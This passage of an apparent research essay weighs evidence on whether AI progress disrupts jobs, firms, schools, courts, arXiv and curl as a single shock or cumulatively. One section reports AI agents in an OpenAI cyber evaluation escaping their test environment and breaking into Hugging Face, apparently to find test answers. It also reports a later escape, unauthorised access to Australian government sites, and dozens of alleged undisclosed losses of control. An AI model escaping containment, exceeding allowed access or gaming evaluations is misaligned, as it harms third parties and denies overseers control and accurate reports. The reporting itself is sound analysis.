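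A shock does not always do such lasting damage. Research cited by Autor and colleagues found that Japan's export surge of 1975 to 1985 had no effect on local employment rates. The areas exposed to the earlier surges from East Asia were richer and better educated than the areas China's exports affected later. By contrast, employment in coal-dependent regions was still depressed more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980. How long a disruption lasts evidently depends on who is affected as well as on its size.

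### How often technology itself jumps

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It chose many of them because they seemed likely to contain a jump. For each trend, it extrapolated past progress and calculated how many years of that progress a new record represented. If the record length for a bridge had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 600 metres, that would be a jump of 120 years.

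In a study of 37 trends, AI Impacts found ten events that clearly jumped more than a century ahead of the earlier trend on at least one measure. They include the George Washington Bridge in 1931, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a superconductor in 1987 that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier materials. AI Impacts also found dozens of smaller or less certain jumps. The ten large jumps show that progress is not always smooth, but they are weak evidence of how common such jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts went looking for them.

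These jumps had very uneven social effects. Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy within a few years. The superconductor is still a specialist material almost four decades later, and a record-breaking bridge mainly benefits the people who cross it. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, completed in 1858, was another of the ten, but it failed within weeks, and there was no lasting connection until 1866.

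Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes economic history as a few long periods of steady growth with rapid transitions between them. He fitted three growth modes, based on hunting, farming and industry, to estimates of world output over two million years. Output grew roughly a hundred times as fast in each mode as in the one before. If another transition followed the same pattern, output might double in a matter of days.

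Hanson himself thought the data suggested this only weakly. There have been only two transitions, and estimates of prehistoric output are partly guesswork. The transitions were also rapid only in relative terms, since farming took thousands of years to spread. A discrete shock is followed by a stable state, but steady growth within the industrial mode has brought one disruption after another, since output in an economy that grows 3% a year more than triples during a forty-year career.

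### Why institutions change late and all at once

In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn argued that machines and materials change first, and the laws and customs that govern their use change later. He named this delay cultural lag. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Dangerous machinery spread through American factories in the late nineteenth century, but injured workers still had to sue their employers and prove negligence, under rules that dated from small workshops. States began to replace those rules with compensation schemes only around 1910.

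Most states then acted within a decade. The lag was long, but the reform was quick, which Ogburn's idea alone does not explain.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that politicians can attend to only a few problems at a time. Most policies therefore stay with specialists who have little reason to change them, until a crisis or a new way of seeing the problem draws wider attention. Jones and Baumgartner later found that most yearly changes in American federal budgets were tiny and a few were enormous. Moderate changes were rarer than they would have been if spending had responded in proportion to many separate events.

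Jones and his colleagues found that changes were less extreme in elections and financial markets than in laws and budgets, where a proposal has to clear more hurdles. Friction would produce this pattern, so sudden changes in budgets probably don't just reflect events like wars and recessions, which also come in bursts.

An invented example shows how friction turns steady pressure into sudden reform. A legislature ignores a problem until it reaches ten units, then spends two years passing a law that removes only those ten units. If the problem grows by one unit a year, drafting begins after ten years. The law passes two years later and cuts the problem from 12 units to 2, so the legislature can ignore it for another eight years. If the problem grows by five units a year, drafting begins after two years, and the problem has reached 20 units by the time the law passes. The law leaves ten, so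 drafting has to start again immediately, and the problem never again falls below ten.

A burst of reform is therefore weak evidence that a disruption was sudden or that society has caught up with it, because the burst may only mean that pressure for reform finally grew strong enough to overcome the obstacles to it.

### How far the comparison goes

Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves, but slowly. In Allen's account, profits from the new industries paid for the capital those industries needed to grow, much as AI revenue now pays for more chips. Yet even in the fastest period between 1760 and 1900, the underlying efficiency of the British economy improved by less than 1% a year, a rate at which it would take more than 70 years to double.

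The time between generations of a technology was also long. AT&T was already installing digital switches when it retired its last manual exchange, so a new generation had begun before the previous one had finished spreading. But by then about sixty years had passed since the company adopted dial telephones, which is longer than most careers. In both the telephone and the China cases, local employment recovered mainly because newcomers took different jobs. That kind of recovery takes years and depends on the new jobs lasting.

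The surviving evidence is biased toward dramatic changes, which are easier to find in the records than slow ones, including slow ones that did serious harm. Feigenbaum and Gross could study telephone operators because newspapers had reported the date of each town's change. An occupation that shrinks as people retire has no such date, and neither does a reform that was never passed.

History also contains few clean tests of repeated disruption. The East Asian export surges of the 1970s and 1980s mostly hit different parts of the United States than the later surge from China did, so few places had to absorb a second shock while still recovering from the first. Rapid self-improvement would make such overlapping shocks common.

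## Evidence from jobs, firms and financial markets since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI companies have released more capable models since. If these models have disrupted work, the effects should be visible in almost four years of payroll, survey and price data. A single shock would appear as a sudden change, such as a fall in hiring, followed by a recovery or a new stable level. Cumulative disruption would appear as an effect that grows with successive generations of models and doesn't fade between them.

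However, a total effect that grows steadily can also come from single shocks that reach firms at different times. Suppose every firm cuts junior hiring by 10% when it adopts AI and never cuts again. If a tenth of firms have adopted AI after one year, a fifth after two and three-tenths after three, total junior hiring is 1%, then 2%, then 3% below its original level. To distinguish this pattern from cumulative disruption, researchers need to know whether the effect on each adopting firm grows as better models arrive, but most studies measure only the total.

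### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of disruption so far is among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could take over.

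Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people therefore had 19% fewer jobs in the most exposed occupations than if their employment there had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Firms were hiring fewer young people but not dismissing more. The losses were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

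By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown since then. (Earlier editions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a different calculation.) The gap widened by about 0.5 percentage points a month up to July 2025 and by about 0.4 points a month afterwards, so its growth has not sped up. METR estimates that capability at Anthropic has grown almost twice as fast since October 2025, but these payrolls do not yet show a similar acceleration.

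A single lasting cut in hiring could produce a gap that widens for years. Suppose everyone starts work at 22, and employers in exposed occupations hire a fifth fewer people from November 2022 onward. After one year, only the number of 22-year-old workers has fallen, so the group aged 22 to 25 is 5% smaller. It is 10% smaller after two years and 20% smaller after four, and then stops shrinking. The gap would be about 13% in July 2025 and 18% in June 2026, close to the actual 15% and 19%.

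In practice people also start jobs at 23, 24 and 25, so the gap from a single cut in hiring would probably level off sooner. If the gap keeps widening well into 2027, a single cut will no longer explain it.

### Remote work, education and the pandemic

The economist David Deming doubts that AI is the main cause of the drop in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), he points out that the drop began about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work instead. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. Beginners may learn less when they rarely meet their colleagues, which would make them less attractive to employers.

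Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation. Adjusting for how often employers offer remote work in each occupation narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed groups only from 18 percentage points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler, who used online career profiles and job advertisements, had found that remote work explained much more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come largely from differences in the data.

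The early fall that Deming describes could be part of a return to normal after exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic. Among young workers, employment in these occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, then returned to its earlier level by November 2022. But relative employment kept falling for more than three years after that, to about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal doesn't explain.

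Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. When the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrinks to 9. In their other sample, it shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The smaller gaps are hard to interpret, because AI may be especially good at replacing knowledge learned from textbooks. In that case, controlling for education would remove part of AI's own effect.

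The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* raises the further objection that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that the job market is weak for young workers in general. It doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI, since the payroll data show the same divergence among occupations that employ few graduates.

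The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large government survey, whose estimate was too imprecise to rule out no gap. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. AI may therefore have disrupted the start of careers in office work but not across the whole economy.

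### Inside firms that use AI

Comparing occupations can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring are the ones that use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in Denmark because they matched a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. They chose 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They compared changes in outcomes between chatbot users and non-users, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't.

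Up to December 2024, the average effects of chatbots on pay and hours were close to zero, and the results rule out effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations was falling in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the fall.

Much had changed within those jobs. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided both chatbots and training, 93% of workers had tried one and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Among users, 85% spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. Some took on new work, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Payroll records don't show when a worker spends an hour checking letters instead of drafting them, because the hours worked stay the same.

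The Danish result is strong evidence against a large, immediate shock from chatbots. It is weaker evidence about later AI systems, because the data end before coding agents came into wide use in 2025. It also doesn't explain why employers that weren't promoting AI were hiring fewer beginners. They may have been reacting to something else, or they may have left posts empty because they expected AI to do the work soon. In the second case, a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss the effect of that expectation on hiring.

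Firms' own reports are consistent with the Danish evidence. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, a survey by Yotzov and colleagues found that many firms had adopted generative AI but noticed few effects on employment or productivity. Firms may overlook gradual changes, though, and few would notice if they advertised fewer jobs than they would have without AI.

Adoption is still far from complete. The share of US businesses with employees that used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025, according to Census Bureau figures compiled in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share rose from 17% to 24% by October 2026. The new question explains at least part of the jump from 10% to 17%, but adoption grew under both versions. Growing adoption could have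 widened the employment gap even if newer models did no more damage than older ones, as in the example of firms that each cut hiring once.

### Why losses can appear before new jobs

Esposito and Zhang explain why a disruption might look worse at first than it proves to be. A software company that already has customers can use AI to answer their questions and almost immediately need fewer hours of work. An entrepreneur can use the same AI to build a new product, but must still make the product reliable, find buyers and arrange distribution before hiring anyone. During that time the entrepreneur may work long hours without appearing on any payroll.

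They find a similar sequence in the spread of computers. From 1982 to 1998, newly founded American firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net total of about a million a year. By 1998, firms founded since 1978 accounted for 42% of payroll employment. These totals exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a firm cannot lose jobs in its first year. Comparing industries is more informative, and it shows that existing firms had already lost ground by 1982 in the industries most exposed to automation. The estimates of new firms' later growth in those industries are too imprecise to be conclusive.

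Their model shows how bottlenecks can hide a disruption. If AI suddenly becomes 50% more efficient, firms need fewer hours for the same output but take years to find customers for additional output. Paid hours fall by 4.6% and recover after about three years. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, firms have time to expand as they automate. Hours then fall by at most 0.23%, just before the fourth year, and recover before the seventh.

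Total employment has not fallen by anything close to 4.6%, so Esposito and Zhang reject a sudden improvement in AI. But the data rule out only a sudden improvement with an effect of about that size. One with a tenth of the effect would be indistinguishable from ordinary economic fluctuations. Esposito and Zhang also compared industries up to early 2026. Among workplaces that existed before ChatGPT, those in industries exposed to AI lost slightly more jobs, but the difference was well within the margin of error. They acknowledge that these data cannot distinguish the slow version of their model from a world in which AI has no effect on payrolls.

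A large effect on one group can be hard to see in such totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers therefore removes at most about 0.6% of the jobs in the sample.

Their model also includes only one improvement. If an equally large one began to spread every year, about seven dips would overlap. Even if all seven reached their lowest point together, which they wouldn't, paid hours would fall by about 1.6% in total. Slow adoption therefore protects considerably against repeated shocks. But when an improvement spreads over two years and firms are slow to expand, a single dip reaches between 1.1% and 1.9%.

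There are early signs that more firms are being founded in industries exposed to AI. Esposito and Zhang cite research by Marchesi and Tang, who found that over 10% more firms were founded in industries where AI is most helpful to a founder. Bena, Bian and Giannetti put the increase in start-ups at about 20% in more exposed industries. So far, new workplaces in exposed industries have not added more payroll jobs than new workplaces elsewhere. The lack of extra jobs may be the delay the model predicts, or the new firms may stay small.

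### Freelancers after successive releases

A new AI model should affect freelancers sooner than employees, because clients hire freelancers one job at a time. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) tracked freelancers on a large online platform before and after the release of ChatGPT and compared them with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could hardly do. Relative to the trend among designers, translators completed about 9% fewer jobs after the release, while web developers completed about 6% more.

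The translators' losses grew from about 7% in the first three months to 12% in the last two of the ten months studied. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. The translators showed no sign of recovery between the releases, which is what cumulative disruption would predict. But the releases were less than four months apart, and clients may have needed time to discover what the first version could do.

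Qiao and colleagues suggest that the same steady improvement can first help an occupation and then harm it. AI that does part of a job lowers a freelancer's costs, but it also leads some clients to do without freelancers. In an invented example, AI that can do a fraction a of the tasks lowers the cost of a job by 4a and what clients will pay by 6a². Work for freelancers increases until AI can do a third of the tasks, returns to its original level at two-thirds, and then falls below it. Anyone who looked only at the first few generations of AI would conclude that it was good for the occupation.

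When the researchers estimated the effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4 separately in 13 kinds of work, some moved from gain to loss and none did the reverse. This fits their theory, though two releases are a limited test. The estimated gains are also doubtful. Photographers, for example, appear to have gained 24% from a text-based chatbot, which suggests that demand for construction designers, the comparison group, was falling for some other reason. If so, web developers may not have gained at all, and translators lost more than the estimate implies.

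Other studies' findings on demand for workers are more consistent for writing than for programming. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites an estimate by Demirci and colleagues that advertised work in writing and coding fell by 21% relative to more manual jobs. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. Programming evidently includes both work that AI replaces and work that AI creates.

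Some freelancers adapted quickly after ChatGPT appeared by moving towards programming. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that they had no significant fall in income, while freelancers who did not move lost a substantial amount. People who can learn to program may have been better placed anyway, so this doesn't show that everyone could have avoided the loss this way. Programming was also among the first skills that later generations of AI could perform, and software development is now one of the occupations in which young American employees have lost ground.

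*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that by late 2026, demand for AI-related work on the platform Upwork was shifting again, towards connecting AI models to other software and producing video with AI. Freelancers who keep up with such changes may earn well, but they have to keep learning. The pattern may be less common among employees, because an employer can move a translator to other work, whereas a freelancer's client would just stop ordering translations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that freelance platforms cover a small part of the labour market and largely leave out teams and firms.

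### What bond investors expected

Financial prices react within days, but they measure investors' expectations rather than what has happened in workplaces. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds before and after 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model between November 2022 and December 2025. Bond yields, the interest rates investors earn by lending to the government, do not depend directly on AI companies' profits, so a change in them might reflect beliefs about the whole economy.

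Yields on long-term bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 dates when users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their predictions for general AI. This is reasonably good evidence that investors react to AI progress. It is not conclusive because, after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the result is statistically significant over 15 trading days either side of a release but not over 30.

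The fall in yields is puzzling, because interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. In both cases, they would have less reason to save. Lower yields could mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption, or consider both extremes less likely. Investors could also expect AI to enrich people who save a large share of their income, or to improve the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors may therefore care who will control the technology as well as how capable it is.

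The bond evidence doesn't show that these changes accumulate. If thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points had all lasted, they would have lowered yields by about three points. But long-term yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022, so either the falls faded or other news outweighed them.

Prices also respond only to surprises. If investors correctly predicted a new model, its release would leave bond prices unchanged even if it put thousands of people out of work. A surprising model could move prices on the day of its release but not affect anyone's job for years.

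### What four years of data can identify

The evidence is enough to reject the idea that ChatGPT caused a large shock to total employment in 2022 or 2023 and that the economy then recovered. It is not yet enough to distinguish repeated disruption by better models from the slow spread of the first ones, because both would produce a growing gap for young workers, and adoption and capability have risen together throughout the period.

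Researchers could test whether hiring falls again after each major AI upgrade by recording when each firm adopted AI and which models it used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't do this with the current ADP data because the firms are anonymous. Danish records already link workplaces' use of AI to pay and employment, so they could support such a comparison if the survey of AI use continued.

Frequent releases make the question harder to answer. The sample used to study bond yields contains one model release from 2022, six from 2023, seven from 2024 and sixteen from 2025. In 2025, a new model arrived about every three weeks, but the researchers tracked yields for six weeks after each release, so these periods overlapped. An effect on hiring would take much longer to appear. To measure how quickly a profession absorbs one generation of AI, researchers need a long gap before the next, and there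 has not been one since 2023.

The data also contain little about AI that substantially speeds up its own development. The Danish records end ten months before the acceleration at Anthropic began, the bond study ends two months after that, and the payroll study includes only about eight months of the faster period. So far, economists have therefore mostly measured the effects of AI systems that people improved largely without help from AI.

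## Evidence from schools, courts, science and regulators since 2022

Universities, courts and software projects usually announce a new rule on a known date, so anyone can see which problem the rule addressed and how long the rule lasted. Payroll records rarely show when a firm changed the way it works. But the best-known cases come from institutions that struggled in public, because a court that never received an invented citation had no reason to announce anything. These cases are useful for seeing how rules fail, but they can't show how common the trouble is or, without a comparison group, what would have happened under different rules.

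### Essays and exams

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Sciences Po in Paris banned students from using it for written work unless their course called for it. Enforcing such a ban requires a way to recognise AI writing, and Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software, released a detector in April. By the end of August, OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector as too inaccurate, and Vanderbilt University in Tennessee had switched off Turnitin's. Vanderbilt calculated that even a 1% error rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had checked the year before.

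In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 for 33 invented students at the University of Reading. Human markers failed to detect 94% of these answers and, on average, gave them higher marks than real students received.

Some universities then stopped relying on detection. In 2025 the University of Sydney began dividing its assessments into supervised ones, where staff control the use of AI, and open ones, where students may use it. This rule is more reliable than a ban because staff don't have to recognise AI writing. But supervision takes more staff time, and the open assignments still have to change. If a student with a new model can match last year's best essay in ten minutes, teachers need a harder assignment, and they will need another when the next model arrives.

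### Invented citations in court

In 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, they stood by the decisions when the court questioned them, and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine that June. A federal judge in Texas had already begun requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any text written by AI, and other judges issued similar orders.

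The problem grew anyway. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions about such material worldwide by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. American Legal Blogger (2026) put the count at 1,598 by 9 June 2026, and the legal-technology company Vaquill (2026) put it at 2,184 by 10 October. The totals appear to come from Charlotin's database. They work out to about 1.8 new decisions a day in 2025, 5.5 a day in the first five months of 2026 and 4.8 a day over the next four months.

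So the rate of new cases may have stopped growing, though it is more than twice the 2025 rate. The database includes only invented citations that somebody noticed, and it may add older decisions late. In Canada, Law360 Canada (2026) found seven decisions flagging invented citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. If many more people now draft their filings with AI, a steady rate would mean that those filings had become more reliable. Nobody counts them, so this is only a possibility.

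Part of the difficulty is that the rules were mainly for lawyers. Only 496 of the 1,598 cases in June involved a lawyer, and professional discipline doesn't apply to people who represent themselves. Lawyers who switched to specialised research software could still get false information. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools produced it 17% to 33% of the time. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, points out that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

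Florida's courts have adopted a rule requiring anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate. The rule is too new to judge, but it should remain useful as AI changes because it applies however a citation was produced. Judges and opposing lawyers will still have to check whether people comply.

### Papers and grant applications

Scientific reviewers face a similar problem, because AI has made papers and applications easier to write but not much easier to judge. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, banned reviewers from using generative AI to assess grant applications. The ban protected the applications' confidentiality but did not limit their number. In 2025 the agency limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after at least one had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

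arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, began by controlling who could submit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes that first-time contributors needed an endorsement from an established author. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for anyone whose paper contained clear proof of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Researchers may still write with AI, as The Next Web explains, provided they check the result.

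CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that arXiv regarded the ban as stricter enforcement of its existing standards. A banned author may also have to get later papers through peer review before posting them, typically three times. By July, arXiv was rejecting a larger share of papers, and the number its moderators held back for closer inspection had risen even faster. Research-integrity experts interviewed for Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban at scale.

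A more basic weakness is that the ban depends on AI making obvious mistakes. If 10,000 AI-written papers arrive in a year and 5% contain an invented reference, the rule catches at most 500. If a better model halves the error rate while submissions double, the rule still catches at most 500, but moderators have 19,500 others to assess instead of 9,500. Similarly, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said that detection software has a "short useful lifetime" because AI tools change and authors adapt.

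### Bug reports to curl

The clearest example of a rule overtaken by better AI comes from curl, a free program for moving data across the internet. Phones, cars and servers contain perhaps 30 billion copies of it, but only a small group maintains it. The project began paying people who reported security flaws in April 2019, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg.

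By 2025, people were using AI to send curl long, confident reports of flaws that did not exist. LWN, a news site about free software, lists Stenberg's attempts to stop them. He added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports and moved them from the reporting service HackerOne to GitHub. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg called the "zig-zagging" unfortunate.

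Within weeks the false reports had almost disappeared. Most reports still came from people using AI, but now they were good. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) estimated that 15% or 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as many as before AI, and that reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. This was a harder problem for the maintainers, who can dismiss a false report but have to find the cause of a real vulnerability, write a repair and warn users. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day. In his *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg describes spending almost all his working time on them and says his wife was worried about his hours.

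Better AI is a more likely explanation for the improved reports than the end of the payments, though ending them may have helped by driving away people who only wanted money. Developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rules at the same time.

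In July the curl team stopped accepting reports. Stenberg recalls immediate relief in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), and the maintainers cut their ordinary backlog to its normal size once they were back. The flood of reports they had feared in August did not come. In his weekly email of 8 August 2026, Stenberg counted seven reports in the first week, only one of them a confirmed vulnerability. But he mentioned another pause in assessing reports in his email of 5 September 2026, and by late October the key maintainers again felt overloaded.

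Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public on GitHub, where volunteers can help. Attackers can read those reports too, a risk the team accepts only for less serious flaws. Public reporting may spread the work among more people, but it doesn't reduce it. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. It had published only 188 in its history up to early May. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service sent 45 more claims at once. The maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs, and eleven of these problems were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

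A developer of another program, HAProxy, replied to Stenberg that AI is clearing out old bugs, some more than ten years old, and that reports may soon decline. If they do, the surge in reports would be a single shock. For example, if a program has 200 old flaws and each new generation of AI finds half of those that remain, the first finds 100, the second 50 and the third 25. But if each generation also makes another 100 flaws detectable, every generation finds 100 and the reports don't decline. Heavy reporting has lasted only eight months, which is too short a time to tell which pattern it is following.

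### The breach of Hugging Face

These four institutions faced a steady flow of papers, filings or reports, while OpenAI and its regulators were responding to one alarming event. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. AI agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for answers to the test. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

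Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report of 26 August that agents had already communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage on an internal system in early July.

On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and would rewrite its safety rules. Anthropic, which had found break-ins by its own models, also suspended some riskier training that month. OpenAI tightened its security, but on 20 September an agent in a training run got out again and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes, yet the run continued for two hours until staff stopped it. The state says OpenAI learned of the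 July attack days later, from Hugging Face. If both accounts are right, the company had become much faster at noticing a problem but still lacked an automatic way to stop it.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, until stricter safeguards were ready. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech report, also describes OpenAI's apology to Australia on 28 September. During training in June, OpenAI's models had entered Australian government websites without permission, and the company admitted it should have told the authorities sooner. It promised to set up a group of independent Australian experts, who are due by the end of the year to recommend better incident reporting.

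OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed an accord with the White House on 29 September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. They promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), not binding, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty under the accord itself. It may still change how companies behave.

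California had more power to compel answers. It opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). It sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all of them. IBTimes UK reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, and cautions that the 80 losses of control should not be counted as 80 successful attacks.

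OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has cooperated with the state. Mills (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that on the day of the suit OpenAI also announced four outside evaluators for its pre-release tests. The state's allegations remain unproven. Even if OpenAI wins, the case may reveal facts that neither the voluntary accord nor the company's own reports have made public.

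### How long laws take

California sued only four months after the breach because it could use general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. New laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply two years later. But the technical standards were late. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

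The first of these duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. If a new generation of AI arrived every six months, there would be 13 generations in that time. The delay gives companies longer to prepare, but lawmakers may find in the meantime that the rules describe an older technology.

American states have been quicker. Illinois enacted a law on AI in employment in August 2024 that took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. From 1 January 2027, it will require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The breach of Hugging Face happened between those two dates. An 18-month gap is reasonable for a law that companies must prepare for, but three generations of AI could arrive in that time.

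Some laws go out of date faster than others. The Illinois law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, a rule that will make as much sense for a model released in 2030 as for one from 2024. A law that applies only above a particular amount of computing power may need frequent revision, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less.

### Opposition to data centres

Society can also slow AI down, as it did when local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in early 2026. Residents usually object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills, and few are trying to give schools and courts more time. But fewer data centres still mean less computing power for training the next models.

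Protests have probably slowed the growth of computing power only slightly so far. If computing power would otherwise double every year, and protests prevented a tenth of each year's new capacity, it would double about every 13 months. The slowdown would be smaller if companies moved the cancelled projects elsewhere, and larger if protests spread to most suitable sites. Twenty cancelled projects are hard to interpret without knowing how many went ahead.

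### Incidents, trends and backlogs

Institutions seem to respond to a trend when their own people do the extra work, and otherwise to wait for an incident. Stenberg saw reports doubling because he had to read them, and arXiv's moderators saw their queue growing. Both changed the rules without waiting for a disaster. The courts' first orders, however, followed the Avianca embarrassment, and OpenAI, the White House and California acted after the July breach, although OpenAI had seen warning signs in May. This pattern resembles earlier policy changes, which came in sudden bursts after long delays. The AI Act is an exception because the Commission proposed it before any comparable incident, but its main duties still don't apply.

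Waiting for public incidents is risky for regulators because companies decide which ones to disclose. If California's figures are right, the public did not know about roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents when the state sued. Regulators would then be responding to a minority of incidents, and possibly an unrepresentative one.

Repeated revision can be a sign that an institution is learning. Sydney no longer depends on detecting AI writing, Florida requires accurate citations whatever tool a lawyer used, and curl's maintainers have learned that they can close for a month without disaster. These rules are better than the ones they replaced. But curl's maintainers were overloaded again within three months of their break, and arXiv's queue kept growing while its rules became stricter. An institution can learn from each disruption and still fall further behind if new work takes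 more time than its improvements save.

Florida's rule could provide better evidence. If invented citations decline faster there than in similar states without such a rule, the rule has probably helped. If they decline at the same rate everywhere, better models are the more likely cause.

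## Experiments and surveys on skills, habits and beliefs

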